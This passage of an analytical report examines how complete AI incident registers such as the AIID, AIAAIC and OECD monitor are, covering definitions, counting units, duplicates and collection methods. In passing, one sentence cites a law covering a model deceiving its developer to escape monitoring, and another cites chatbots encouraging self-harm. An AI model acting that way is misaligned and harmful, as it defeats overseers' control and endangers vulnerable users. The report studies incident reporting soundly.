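# Estimating the completeness of AI incident reporting

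## What it means for AI incident reporting to be complete

AI incident reporting is the collection of records about events in which artificial intelligence systems cause harm, such as when a self-driving car hits a cyclist or a scammer uses a cloned voice to persuade a pensioner to transfer her savings. Older industries have kept incident records for decades, and *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) credits such records with making aviation, nuclear power and medicine safer. AI incident reporting is newer and relies heavily on what journalists happen to cover. No one assumes that the resulting collections include every incident, but it is harder to determine how much they do include. This matters to anyone who wants to use them to identify trends.

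A register is any organised record of incidents, public or confidential. The AI Incident Database (AIID) is a public register that editors build by hand from submitted reports, mostly news articles. The AIAAIC Repository (AI, algorithmic, and automation incidents and controversies) is also public. It began in June 2019 as a private project on the reputational risks of AI, according to the *AIAAIC Repository* entry in the OECD's catalogue of AI tools. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM), which classifies news stories automatically. Under mandated reporting, the law requires companies to notify a regulator of certain events, as the European Union's AI Act does for "serious incidents".

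### The fraction

A register's completeness is the share of incidents of a given kind, in a given place and period, that it records. If faulty face-matching led to 60 wrongful arrests in some country last year and a register records 15 of them, the register is 25 percent complete for that kind of incident in that country and year. The same register may be 2 percent complete for voice-cloning fraud.

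A register's completeness is the number of incidents it records divided by the total number that occurred. When Mengesha and colleagues wrote, the AIID held 1,460 incidents and the AIM 9,218. A register has no entries for incidents that nobody recorded, so the total has to come from outside it and is nearly always an estimate. A register alone gives only a lower bound, because the true total cannot be smaller than the number already recorded. Mengesha and colleagues use the public databases this way, as a lower bound on harm. But a lower bound of 1,460 is consistent with a true total of 1,600 or of several million.

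The numerator can also be wrong. The AIID records publicly documented allegations, and its editors do not adjudicate every claim, according to *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026). An alleged incident that never happened, or a second entry for the same event, adds to the numerator without belonging in the denominator. The database also keeps updating its figures for earlier years, as Our World in Data warns in *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025), a chart of AIID counts from 2012 to 2024.

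### Incidents, hazards and near misses

The definition says "of a stated kind" because registers collect different things. The OECD distinguishes AI incidents from AI hazards by whether actual harm has occurred, and its *Name it to tame it* describes actual harm as a risk that has materialised. The OECD defines an AI incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads to injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, a violation of rights, or damage to property, communities or the environment. An AI hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to one of those harms.

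A near miss is an event in which something went wrong and almost caused harm. The AIID counts near misses as incidents, which it calls "near harm", if something outside the system prevented the harm. Atherton and McGregor give the example of a bank employee who stops a customer from sending money to a voice-cloning fraudster, which qualifies. A robot that detects its own abnormal movement and shuts itself down usually does not qualify, because a built-in safeguard prevented the harm. A paper showing that a type of model is vulnerable to a theoretical attack counts only as an "issue" and is not included in the incident total.

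Legal definitions also differ on whether an incident requires actual harm. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, found that the EU's definition of a "serious incident" does, while California's SB 53, a law on developers of the most capable models, also covers some events that only raise the risk of catastrophe, such as a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring.

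The AIM held 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards, so hazards made up more than a third of its entries. An estimate of completeness for actual harm must exclude these hazards from the numerator and unreported close calls from the denominator. Dividing all 14,530 entries by the number of harmful events that occurred would not give the proportion of those events that were reported, and the result could exceed 100 percent.

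### Why a rising count is ambiguous

*The AI Index*, Stanford University's annual statistical survey of the field, lists 149 incidents for 2023, 233 for 2024 and 362 for 2025, according to *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026), a paper on the evaluation of advanced AI systems. According to the paper, the rise is a sign that deployment is advancing faster than the means of assuring safety. That may be true, but the counts alone are not enough to establish it.

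Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, name three things that an uncorrected count mixes together: how often a given amount of use does harm, how much use there is, and how readily people notice and report the harm. The amount of use in which a harm could occur is called exposure; for cars it might be miles driven, for chatbots conversations held. In the simplest case the three multiply:

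recorded incidents = exposure × harm per use × completeness

Suppose an AI assistant answers questions about medicines. In its first year, people consult it a million times and one consultation in 1,000 leads to harm. A register records 5 percent of the 1,000 resulting incidents, or 50. In the second year, the register gains 100 new records. Several different changes could explain the increase.

| What changed | Consultations | Harms per 1,000 | Incidents that occurred | Completeness | Records |
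|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (First year) | 1 million | 1 | 1,000 | 5% | 50 |
| Each use became more harmful | 1 million | 2 | 2,000 | 5% | 100 |
| People used it more | 2 million | 1 | 2,000 | 5% | 100 |
| Reporting improved | 1 million | 1 | 1,000 | 10% | 100 |
| All three moved | 3 million | 0.5 | 1,500 | 6.7% | 100 |

The bottom row is the awkward one. There the assistant became twice as safe per consultation while the number of records doubled.

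If the company publishes its usage figures, an analyst can identify the history in which consultations doubled and nothing else changed. She still cannot tell the more harmful assistant from the better-reported one, because both had a million consultations and produced 100 records. The more harmful assistant had 2,000 incidents and the better-reported one had 1,000, but she can only calculate those numbers from the 100 records by dividing by completeness. An estimate of completeness therefore separates better reporting from the other two causes, and usage data then separate those two from each other.

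An analyst can sometimes estimate a trend without knowing how complete the reporting is. If completeness was the same in both years, it cancels when the analyst divides one year's count by the other's. Mengesha and colleagues rely on this when they argue that comparisons over time withstand stable biases better than absolute totals do. But nobody has shown that the biases in AI reporting are stable, and there is reason to doubt it. Daniel Atherton, an editor at the AIID, told TIME magazine that the rise in recorded incidents partly reflects closer media scrutiny of AI (Booth 2026, *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms*). *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal for insuring AI agents (software that takes actions on a user's behalf), describes two opposing effects on the AIID's counts. Public attention to AI brings in more reports, but growing familiarity makes any single mishap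 less newsworthy. The paper suggests, without measuring it, that the second effect heavily dominates, in which case the rising counts would understate the growth in harm.

The OECD interprets its own data cautiously. Its *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* sorts the AIM's stories into 14 themes and describes increasing, intermittent and declining patterns of media coverage. Little more can be concluded from reported incidents alone.

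Making reports compulsory should raise completeness, but it does not account for exposure, meaning how much and in what conditions the systems are used. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) makes this point about the crash reports that the US road-safety regulator requires from operators of automated vehicles. A fleet that drives more miles has more opportunities to crash, so even a perfect list of crashes would not rank the fleets by safety without data on mileage and driving conditions.

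### A large register can still mislead

Completeness is easy to confuse with representativeness, which is how closely the mix of incidents in a register matches the mix in the world. Suppose that 1,000 incidents occurred and 200 of them were severe. A register with 50 incidents, 10 of them severe, is only 5 percent complete, but its severe share of 20 percent is correct. A second register has 500 incidents, 180 of them severe. It is ten times as complete, but its severe share of 36 percent is too high because it includes 90 percent of the severe incidents and only 40 percent of the rest.

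Fairness requires every incident to have the same capture probability, meaning the same chance of entering the register, but completeness depends only on the average of those chances. A register that is 90 percent complete might therefore lack every incident from a country that accounts for a tenth of all incidents.

The existing AI registers look skewed as well as sparse. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) assembled 1,331 incidents involving children from the AIM, the AIAAIC Repository and the AIID. This collection is large by the field's standards, but the paper warns that it favours acute and legally visible events. Emotional dependence on a chatbot builds up slowly and rarely produces a single event to report. The collection also contains no child's own account. Adding more news articles of the same sort would fix neither problem. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), which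 catalogues 487 records of failures and attacks involving AI agents, acknowledges that its counts depend on who publishes, and one independent research site supplies the largest share of its sources. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which considered incidents alongside companies' disclosures to investors, notes that incident databases overrepresent large, English-speaking companies because they rely on media coverage.

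Self-driving cars allow a rough check, because California requires companies that test them to report their collisions. Abraham and colleagues found that the AIID recorded between 0 and 4 self-driving incidents a month from 2019 to early 2025, while California recorded between 0 and 22 collisions. The correlation between the monthly counts was only 0.123, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. A small but representative sample should rise and fall with the fuller record, though only loosely when there are so few incidents a month. The AIID also included some events from outside California. The weak correlation therefore suggests, but does not prove, that the AIID's sample is skewed.

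Completeness is also separate from the quality of each record. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) observes that public databases mostly hold high-level information, which is enough to sort incidents into broad classes and spot trends. Developers can collect far more detail about their own systems. A register with one line on every incident in the world would be 100 percent complete, but an engineer looking for a cause might learn much more from a company's thorough file on a dozen failures, even though that file would be close to zero percent complete.

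### Who wants the number, and whether anyone has it

Regulators need some idea of completeness to judge whether a jump in reports calls for intervention or only shows that a reporting rule has begun to work. Insurers need it because premiums depend on how often losses occur, and *Underwriting the Agent Economy* faces this problem when it compares incidents with the growth in use. Researchers need it for almost any rate they compute from the public databases. Mengesha and colleagues consulted 42 people who work on AI risk and safety in industry, government, civil society and research, and then surveyed 44, of whom 90 percent rated the project's aims as needed or greatly needed. Those aims were to identify measurable types of incident and to estimate their frequency, severity and change over time. This support is unsurprising from people who work on AI risk, and the questions were not about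 completeness as such, but estimating frequency from a partial register requires knowing how complete it is.

A philanthropist or government agency that wants to fund better reporting over ten or twenty years needs a goal it can measure progress towards. A completeness percentage could serve as that goal, as it has for asteroid surveys, which have worked towards finding 90 percent of near-Earth asteroids above a given size.

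As of October 2026, however, no one appears to have published an overall completeness percentage for AI incidents. The literature offers only qualitative descriptions. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* says its entries are likely to be only a subset of all incidents and hazards. Mengesha and colleagues write that the news-based databases capture "only a fraction" of AI harms, *The Watchtower Imperative* calls the yearly counts "severe underestimates", and Atherton told Booth that all the world's reporting is a fraction of what people experience. These judgements agree, and some come from the people who run the registers. But "a fraction" could mean 80 percent or 0.01 percent, and an insurer or a funder would act very differently on the two.

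A single completeness percentage for all AI incidents would depend heavily on how small a harm can be and still count, because minor harms that nobody thinks worth reporting can increase the denominator almost without limit. It is more reasonable to estimate completeness for one narrow kind of incident, such as self-driving car collisions in one state, where two counts exist and can be compared.

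## Deciding what counts as one incident

To estimate what share of one state's self-driving car collisions a register contains, an analyst first has to decide what counts as a collision. She has to decide whether a scraped kerb counts, and whether a five-car pile-up is one collision or several. She also has to set the place and period, and then apply the same choices when counting collisions in the register and when estimating how many occurred.

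### Two definitions of an incident

There is no standard definition of an AI incident. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, found no consensus as of July 2025. They describe four levels. The lowest is a hazard, a dangerous condition in a system, which becomes a "situation" once the system interacts with the outside world. Next is a near miss, and the highest level is an event that did harm.

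The AIID counts "an alleged harm or near harm event" to people, property or the environment, so it starts at the third rung. The OECD starts at the fourth because its definitions paper, *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024), classes near misses as hazards.

The AIID's Incident 8, in which Uber's self-driving cars ran red lights, is an incident under the AIID's definition but a hazard under the OECD's. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) gives it as an example of near harm. An analyst who checked the AIM's incidents against the AIID's list would mark it as missing, even if the AIM had correctly filed it as a hazard.

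Perset and Aranda include harm that a company does while developing a system, such as infringing copyright by training a model on proprietary material. Atherton and McGregor tell the AIID's editors not to record an event merely because someone collected data for AI training, since the AI itself must have helped to cause the harm. So this infringement would probably be an incident for the OECD but not for the AIID.

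### From a vague question to a countable one

"Are chatbots dangerous for suicidal people?" is a reasonable question, but nobody can count the answer. Mengesha and colleagues propose a template called SORT, inspired by one that medical researchers use to frame clinical questions. The letters stand for subject (who or what is at risk), opportunity (what exposes them to the harm), risk event (the harm that the analyst counts) and timeframe. The finished question has this form:

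Among *subjects* with this *opportunity*, how many *risk events* occur per *timeframe*?

For chatbots and self-harm, their subjects are conversations between US users and conversational AI systems, which also specifies the place. The opportunity arises when the user seeks support for suicidal thoughts or self-harm. The risk event is a conversation in which the system encourages those thoughts or fails to discourage them, and the timeframe is a calendar year.

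Mengesha and colleagues designed SORT to compare harm between two periods, but a completeness estimate needs the same precision. The analyst must use the same criteria to count the incidents in the register (the numerator) and all the incidents that occurred (the denominator).

What counts as one incident depends largely on the unit of study. Suppose a man talks to a chatbot on 40 evenings and gets a harmful reply on ten of them. This is ten incidents if we count affected conversations and one if we count affected users. Both counts are legitimate, but a register of court cases would look far less complete if we counted conversations.

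A question can also be too narrow. Mengesha and colleagues give the example of teenagers who die by suicide with a language model's assistance. A database search on those terms would find few full matches and many partial ones, such as adults who died or teenagers who survived. Mengesha and colleagues treat a high ratio of partial to full matches as a sign that the question should be broadened. Broadening it also makes the completeness estimate less sensitive to single records. If a register holds two of ten cases, one more record raises its completeness from 20 to 30 percent.

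### One system, many victims

In *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants*, McGregor, Paeth and Lam (2022) call the AIID's definition of an incident "eventy", because a risk has to be realised before it counts. In 2022 the AIID had at least nine reports about facial recognition at Israeli checkpoints for Palestinians, but its editors were waiting for a known misidentification before recording an incident. Software repeats its mistakes, however, and McGregor and colleagues also note that if someone reported every misidentification, editors would soon fall behind because they had to process each one by hand.

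A "variant" is an incident with the same causes, similar harms and the same AI system as one already in the database. It takes the original incident's number with a suffix. This saves work for editors, but analysts still have to decide whether an incident with 200 variants counts as one incident or 201.

The AIID's rules also allow the same harm to be counted twice. Atherton and McGregor allow editors to record a coordinated campaign as one incident and a notable event within it as another. They warn against creating a record for every post or target, but the total number of incident records is still not a count of separate events.

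The OECD's definition does not settle what counts as one incident either. It covers an "event, circumstance or series of events", and Perset and Aranda explain that smaller incidents could accumulate into one serious incident.

Australia's automated debt scheme, Robodebt, could count as one incident or as hundreds of thousands, depending on whether the unit is the scheme, the person affected or the debt. The scheme compared welfare recipients' records with income data from the tax office, calculated supposed overpayments and issued debt notices, according to the University of Queensland's *How to avoid algorithmic decision-making mistakes*. It wrongly recovered money from 381,000 people. The public broadcaster ABC's *Government to pay back $721m as it scraps Robodebt* (2020) reported that the government would waive 470,000 debts and that more than 370,000 people were affected. The AI Incident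 Database records all of this as one incident, *Incident 57*, with 39 reports attached.

Dividing that one incident by 381,000 people would give a completeness of about 0.0003 percent, which is meaningless because the single entry covers all of them. The numerator and denominator need the same unit. To count people, the analyst must also look up the number elsewhere, since the entry gives only "hundreds of thousands".

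Suppose that nine other faulty government systems were running in Australia in the same years. Each wronged 10,000 people five times each, and no two systems wronged the same person. Register A lists only Robodebt, and Register B lists only the other nine.

| Unit | Total | Held by Register A | Held by Register B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty system | 10 | 1 (10%) | 9 (90%) |
| Wrong decision | 920,000 | 470,000 (51%) | 450,000 (49%) |
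| Person harmed | 471,000 | 381,000 (81%) | 90,000 (19%) |

A regulator looking for faulty systems would prefer Register B, and a lawyer estimating compensation would prefer Register A. An analyst who wants an error rate would count decisions, because she can divide the number of wrong decisions by the total the systems made. None of these units is the only correct one, so anyone reporting a completeness figure has to state which unit they used.

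Even the number of wrong decisions depends on the test for "wrong". A *Guardian* story attached to Incident 57 reported that the government had cut 7,456 debts to zero and reduced another 12,524 between July 2016 and March 2017. By 2020 the government had admitted that the scheme was unlawful and was giving up 470,000 debts. The 2017 and 2020 figures cover different periods and reflect different standards. A debt calculated correctly under the scheme's own formula would count as wrong only under the later standard.

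The choice of unit also affects which period an incident falls in. The AI Incident Database dates an ongoing episode from the first harm, so it dates Robodebt to 1 July 2015. A search for incidents dated 2017 would therefore miss the scheme, although people were still receiving notices that year and much of the press coverage appeared then. If the analyst counts decisions instead, each debt belongs to the year the agency issued it. Paeth and colleagues describe a harder case in the Netherlands, where the authorities wrongly accused families of childcare benefit fraud, in part because of a discriminatory algorithm. It is unclear when the algorithm entered the process, and the harm continued long after the accusations because many children went into foster care.

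An analyst also needs a rule for deciding where an incident happened. In one AIID incident, groups allegedly linked to the Kremlin used AI to spread disinformation in Latin America. She could assign it to Russia or to every country where people read the material. If her denominator comes from a national survey of victims, she has to assign incidents by where the victims live.

### Near misses, disputed causes and composite stories

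Counting near misses as incidents will usually lower completeness, because a near miss leaves no injury to treat or loss to claim for, so people have little reason to record it.

Disputed causation is harder to handle. The AIID's editors ask whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI system. The system need not be the sole cause. Paeth and colleagues acknowledge that this counterfactual question may be impossible to answer.

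Suppose a register holds 40 cases in which a family blames a chatbot for a suicide. In 15 of them, the death would not have happened without the chatbot. The same is true of 35 other deaths that nobody connected with AI. The register therefore contains 15 of the 50 deaths it should, so its completeness is 30 percent. An analyst who counted all 40 allegations as true would divide 40 by 50 and report 80 percent.

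In practice she will not know which 15 cases are real. She could count allegations in both the numerator and the denominator, but then she would be measuring how well the register collects allegations. She could instead give each case a probability of being real and add the probabilities. If the 40 cases averaged 37.5 percent, they would contribute 15 to the numerator. It would be simpler to calculate completeness twice, with and without the doubtful cases. Some of the AIID's data already suit this approach. In the scheme Paeth and colleagues describe for classifying the technical causes of incidents, annotators mark each fact as either known or potential.

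Annotators will still disagree. In another AIID classification scheme, which covers types of harm, better definitions and examples reduced disagreement but did not eliminate it. A sensible check is to have two people independently classify the same sample of cases and see how much the numerator changes.

Composite stories, which describe a pattern or a total instead of a single event, can distort the count more than either of these problems. When Mengesha and colleagues used the AIID to answer their self-harm question, they found two matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025. Six of the 12 concerned individual people, three reported safety tests in which chatbots gave harmful replies, and three were composites. A language model estimated how many instances of harm each entry represented, and its total rose from two in 2024 to between 10,014 and 110,025 in 2025. Nearly all of the increase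 came from two of the composites.

Mengesha and colleagues estimate from usage data that about 4 million such conversations took place in 2025. By that estimate, the AIID would be 0.00015 percent complete if only the six individual cases counted, once each, and up to 2.8 percent complete with the composites. One of the two large composites was based on a statement by OpenAI about how many users show signs of suicidal thinking. That is closer to a count of opportunities for harmful replies than a count of the replies themselves, so there is a good case for leaving it out of the numerator.

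The AIM had 77 matching entries for 2025, but only three cases remained after Mengesha and colleagues removed composites and duplicates. They argue that a database that overcounts some incidents probably still gives a reasonable lower bound on most forms of harm. In a completeness estimate, however, every spurious entry makes the database look more complete than it is.

### How a narrower definition raises completeness

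Suppose that self-driving cars in one state had 900 near misses and 100 harmful events last year, and that 20 of the harmful events injured or killed someone. A register holds 50 of these 1,000 events. Its completeness depends on which of the 1,000 the analyst counts as incidents.

| What counts as an incident | Occurred | Recorded | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any harm or near miss | 1,000 | 50 | 5% |
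| Any harm | 100 | 30 | 30% |
| Injury or death | 20 | 14 | 70% |

Narrowing the definition raises completeness from 5 to 70 percent without any new reports. The register still lacks 70 harmful events, but only six of them count as missing under the narrowest definition. Legal definitions can have the same effect. A regulator that collects only "serious incidents", as the EU's AI Act defines them, might have reports of nearly all of those and still know about very few of the harms AI causes.

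Narrowing the definition raises a register's completeness if the register captured a smaller share of the excluded cases than of the remaining ones, and lowers it if that share was larger. Researchers who classified Robodebt for the AIID noted that it did not meet their definition of AI and was probably a rules-based system with no machine learning. If the analyst in the earlier illustration counted only machine learning systems, and the other nine systems all qualified, Robodebt would drop out of the count. Register A's completeness, measured in people, would fall from 81 percent to zero, and Register B's would rise from 19 percent to 100.

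Definitions also change while a register is running. In 2024 Paeth and colleagues wrote that the AIID recorded harms to society as incidents even when no individual victim was identifiable. Their example was a claim that YouTube's recommendations had steered election-fraud videos towards the viewers most sceptical of the result. Under Atherton and McGregor's October 2026 guide, a study that reports a pattern without identifying specific events is an "issue", so a similar claim might no longer count as an incident. The new rules apply by default to new records and those under active revision, and the editors leave broad clean-up of older records to separate projects. The database may therefore contain older incidents that its editors would not accept today. An analyst comparing its completeness in 2024 and 2027 would first have to reclassify both years' records under one set of rules.

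## How the public databases and the OECD monitor collect incidents

A register can apply its definition only to events that reach it. The AIID relies on people to find incidents, and the AIM relies on software that filters the news. Either method can miss incidents, and the software can also record one incident as several entries.

### The AIID relies on a few people

Anyone can submit a report to the AI Incident Database (AIID), which uses "report" to mean a source document such as a news article. The AIID encourages people to submit an event even if they are unsure whether it qualifies. The contributor enters the document's web address, title, author, date and full text, and adds an incident number if the database already covers the event. The database also accepts court filings, regulators' notices and, when no better evidence exists, first-hand social media posts. The document must be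 public, so a victim whose story nobody has published would first have to post it somewhere.

An editor then decides whether the report describes an incident. Atherton and McGregor give editors five questions to answer. Is there a specific event? Can they identify an AI system, even if they don't know the exact model? Did the system help to cause the harm? Was there harm, or a credible near miss? Does at least one source support the essential facts? A chatbot outage does not qualify, however many users complain, unless it caused serious harm such as interrupting emergency care. A precedent invented by a lawyer's AI tool is normally a product error if she catches it in her draft, but it is an incident if she files it with a court.

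The editor also searches for an existing entry on the same event. If there is one, a second article, a later lawsuit or a regulator's finding becomes another report under the same incident number. This is why Mengesha and colleagues counted 5,866 submissions but only 1,460 incidents, about four submissions per incident.

Of those submissions, 4,932 came from 123 named contributors and 934 were anonymous. Most of the named contributors submit little. Agarwal and Nene (2025), in *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development*, found that the top seven submitters had supplied more than 70 percent of the 657 incidents in the database in May 2024. One of the seven was "Anonymous", which may stand for many people, and another was the AIAAIC Repository.

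The AIID has since come to depend even more on one person. By May 2024, its lead editor, Daniel Atherton, had submitted 149 of the 657 incidents. By July 2026, the database's leaderboard listed 902 under his name, 753 more, while the whole database had grown by about 800. The totals come from slightly different dates, and Atherton may have entered incidents that other people spotted, but he seems to have submitted roughly nine in ten of the incidents added since May 2024. If he had half as much time for the work next year, the number of incidents added could fall sharply even if AI did no less harm.

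The AIID lists only two incident editors, Atherton and the database's founder, Sean McGregor. It also names teams at Georgetown University and the University of California, Irvine, that have collected many incidents still awaiting entry, so some of the incidents missing from the database have already been identified.

According to Mengesha and colleagues, most contributors submit incidents after reading an article about them rather than searching systematically, although some use keyword alerts or translation software. Which incidents are recorded therefore depends heavily on what contributors read. Agarwal and Nene found that the *Guardian* was the most common source, with 143 reports, followed by *The Verge*, the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post* and *Wired*. An incident that only a Tamil-language newspaper covered would be much less likely to be recorded.

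### The AIM filters a news feed

The AIM takes its material from Event Registry, a news service that processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same happening into an "event". The OECD has used the following procedure since November 2024:

1. The AIM retrieves events that Event Registry has tagged with an AI concept, such as "machine learning", "self-driving car" or "facial recognition".
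2. A small language model (GPT-4o mini) screens a summary of each event and discards those that look irrelevant. A larger model (GPT-4o) sorts the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated events.
3. The models classify the individual articles in the same way, and the most common label wins. If two of an event's three articles describe a hazard, an event first labelled an incident becomes a hazard.
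4. Another model (o3-mini) writes a title and summary and fills in details such as the country and type of harm. It uses three articles from different outlets, chosen by the outlets' rankings in their own countries.
5. The software finds the ten existing entries with the most similar summaries, and o3-mini decides whether the new event belongs with any of them. If it doesn't, it becomes a new entry.

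An incident can drop out at the first step if the press never mentions AI. A story about a hospital whose "software" sent patients home too early might not get an AI tag, and then it would never reach the models.

The models analyse about 1,000 events a day. The OECD says in one place that they identify around 10 incidents and hazards a day, and in another that they identify around 30, so they reject 97 to 99 percent of events. Most of the rejected events are presumably product launches, share price movements and the like. But if just 1 percent of them were actually incidents or hazards, the AIM would miss about 10 a day, as many as it adds according to the OECD's lower figure. The OECD's description of the method includes no error rate.

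The AIM also tends to split incidents. It adds articles to an event for only four days, a period meant to cover the peak of media attention, and the OECD acknowledges that later articles are likely to become a separate event. If a robotaxi hits a cyclist on a Monday, Tuesday's articles would be added to the same entry, but articles about the cyclist's lawsuit six weeks later and the regulator's findings the following year may each start a new one. The AIID would file all of these articles under a single incident number.

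Splitting one incident into several entries makes a register look more complete than it is. Suppose that 1,000 incidents occurred and the AIM picked up 100 of them, but split 20 of those into three entries each. It would then have 140 entries, and an analyst who counted each entry as a separate incident would report 14 percent completeness instead of 10 percent.

The comparison with existing entries in step five should catch some of these duplicates, but Mengesha and colleagues still found many more in the AIM than in the AIID, along with more composite stories. After they removed both, few of the AIM's self-harm matches remained. Counts for other subjects may shrink less, because self-harm attracts a lot of commentary and long-running lawsuits. Still, the AIM's total of 9,218 incidents counts entries, and the number of separate events is probably much lower.

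Cleaning up the whole register would be laborious. The AIM still had a batch download in August 2024, but Ledford (2025), in *Does artificial intelligence harm labour?*, found that it left out the field showing who was affected. By 2026, users could export no more than 100 results at a time, according to Mengesha and colleagues, who got round the limit by changing the search dates and combining the results. Exporting all 9,218 incidents this way would take at least 93 downloads.

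Before November 2024, the AIM used older machine learning techniques, and the OECD is now reclassifying the earlier entries with the new procedure. Until it finishes, a difference between the 2023 and 2025 figures may reflect the change in method rather than a change in incidents.

The OECD plans to add public submissions, court rulings and regulators' decisions to its incident monitor, the AIM. These sources should make the AIM more complete, but they would also raise its counts, and readers could easily mistake the increase for a rise in harm.

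### The AIAAIC includes controversies

The AIAAIC Repository also takes submissions from anyone and reviews them before publication. Agarwal and Nene submitted an incident to both the AIAAIC and the AIID to see how each handled it, and found the processes similar. In May 2024 the AIAAIC had 905 entries and the AIID had 657.

The AIAAIC's lead may come partly from its wider scope, which includes "controversies" as well as incidents. Its entries for 2024 included OpenAI's collection of YouTube videos to train GPT-4 and scientific journals that published papers with AI-generated introductions. Agarwal and Nene point out that the journal papers do not meet the OECD's definition of an incident, and that whether the YouTube case counts depends on the definition.

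The AIAAIC's definition is narrower than the AIID's in one respect, because it describes an incident as an event that "becomes public". A failure that a company successfully hides is outside the AIAAIC's scope, but under the AIID's definition it counts as an incident the database has missed. Basing the denominator of a completeness estimate on the AIAAIC's definition would therefore exclude hidden failures and make the estimate higher.

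In 2024 the AIAAIC recorded each incident's country and sector, which the AIID did not. Of the AIAAIC's 905 incidents, 47 percent were in the United States alone and 21 percent concerned media, entertainment, sport or the arts. The public could see the data in a Google Sheet, but only premium members could see the details of harms. Contributors' names were private, so outsiders could not check whether the AIAAIC depended on a handful of people as the AIID does.

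The two databases are also not independent. The AIAAIC had supplied 25 of the AIID's incidents by May 2024, which matters when estimating the number of missing incidents from the overlap between the lists.

### One subject in two registers

Ledford searched the AIM and the AIID on 1 August 2024 for incidents that affected workers. The AIM returned 600 incidents and the AIID 57, but the searches differed in almost every respect other than date and topic.

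| | AIM | AIID |
|---|---|---|
| Country | United States only | Any |
| Period | January 2023 to August 2024 | All years |
| Method | Automatic "workers" label | Keyword search, then classification by hand |
| Harms that had not yet happened | Included | Excluded |
| Incidents found | 600 | 57 |

The wider range of countries and years should have favoured the AIID, but the AIM's label was much looser. It covered people under pressure to build AI systems as well as people whose work AI changed or replaced. Of the 600 incidents, 35 percent were labelled "future threat", and without those the AIM would have had about 390.

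The AIID had no label for workers, so Ledford downloaded all 721 incidents and searched the attached articles for seven terms, such as "hiring" and "worker death". This produced about 126 candidates. Ledford kept the 57 in which AI had already harmed workers or put them at risk in the workplace, and left out cases such as errors in unemployment benefits. All six incidents that matched "scheduling" were relevant, but only 11 of the 33 that matched "compensation" were.

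The AIID may have contained other labour incidents that matched none of the seven terms. If an analyst cannot find an incident in the register, she leaves it out of her numerator, as she would if nobody had submitted it. Poor labelling can therefore make a register look less complete than it is, at least for one kind of harm.

News coverage also influences the AIM's figures. Its worker incidents were concentrated in arts, entertainment and recreation, a sector Ledford suspects the press over-represents. Hollywood's strikes, which were partly about AI, received heavy coverage regardless of how much harm AI was doing there compared with workplaces such as warehouses.

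The study shows that two registers' incident counts on a single subject can differ widely, but the figures do not establish which register is more complete. Ledford did not match the two lists, so all or hardly any of the 57 incidents could be among the 600.

### Why the AIID is not 16 percent complete

It is tempting to treat the larger register as the truth and divide 1,460 by 9,218, which gives about 16 percent. But the AIM is also missing incidents. If both registers covered the same kind of incident in the same places and years, and neither had duplicates, the unknown total would cancel out:

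AIID count ÷ AIM count = AIID completeness ÷ AIM completeness

The AIID would then be about 16 percent as complete as the AIM. The counts would be the same whether the AIM held half of all incidents and the AIID 8 percent, or the AIM held one in a thousand and the AIID about 0.016 percent.

Even this weaker conclusion fails, because the registers do not count the same things. The AIID includes near misses that would be classed as hazards in the AIM, and the AIM contains many duplicates. If cleaning the AIM removed 60 percent of its incidents, the ratio would rise from 16 to 40 percent with no change in the AIID.

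The ratio also doesn't show whether the AIM contains the AIID's incidents. If the two lists shared no incidents and every entry was a separate incident, at least 10,678 incidents would have occurred, and the AIID would be at most 14 percent complete. Somebody has to match the lists entry by entry to find out how many incidents they share.

### Companies and governments have not joined in

The AIID's founder, McGregor, intended companies and governments to collect incidents too and share them in a federated system, meaning a network of separate registers. In *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* (2026), he concedes that after eight years this system has not formed as he had hoped.

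Companies know the most about their own failures, but McGregor argues that they avoid documenting harm because the records could help people who sue them. Many do collect what he calls "incident analogues", such as user complaints, bug reports and notes on flaws in a model. These files probably include some of the incidents missing from the public registers.

McGregor thinks a public collection of harms is politically difficult for governments because it would increase the legal liability of powerful companies. Governments have long collected and shared information about security vulnerabilities, but most people accept that as useful to everyone. He expects a difficult political balance over H.R. 9333, a bill introduced in the US Congress in June 2026 that would define the kinds of incident and set out a path to federal reporting. This is an insider's judgement, and he cites no survey of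 companies or officials, but he has consulted with researchers and governments on six continents.

McGregor advises companies to collect incidents internally and have their lawyers turn them into engineering requirements. This might well make products safer, but it would not add entries to a public register. He advises governments to start with security incidents, where there is less opposition. If they do, official data will improve first for attacks on AI systems and only later for harms caused by systems that are working normally, such as wrongly refused loans.

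To reduce the fear of punishment, aviation lets pilots report their mistakes to NASA, which cannot penalise them. Pilots who file promptly also get limited immunity for inadvertent violations. The Federation of American Scientists has proposed a voluntary AI reporting hub inspired partly by this scheme. Turri (2026), in *Exploring the AI Incident Documentation Practice*, suggested a channel that would remove identifying details so that engineers and whistleblowers could report without fear. The Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software, has proposed a Shared AI Findings Exchange, mainly for security incidents. According to CircleID's *Safe for Whom?*, an opinion piece from August 2026, the participating organisations would be at the centre of the exchange, and governments could take part only as observers.

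A confidential scheme could be far more complete than any public database, but an outside analyst could use it only if the operator published at least how many reports it received, by type of incident and period. The analyst would not need to read the individual reports.

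## What the law requires to be reported

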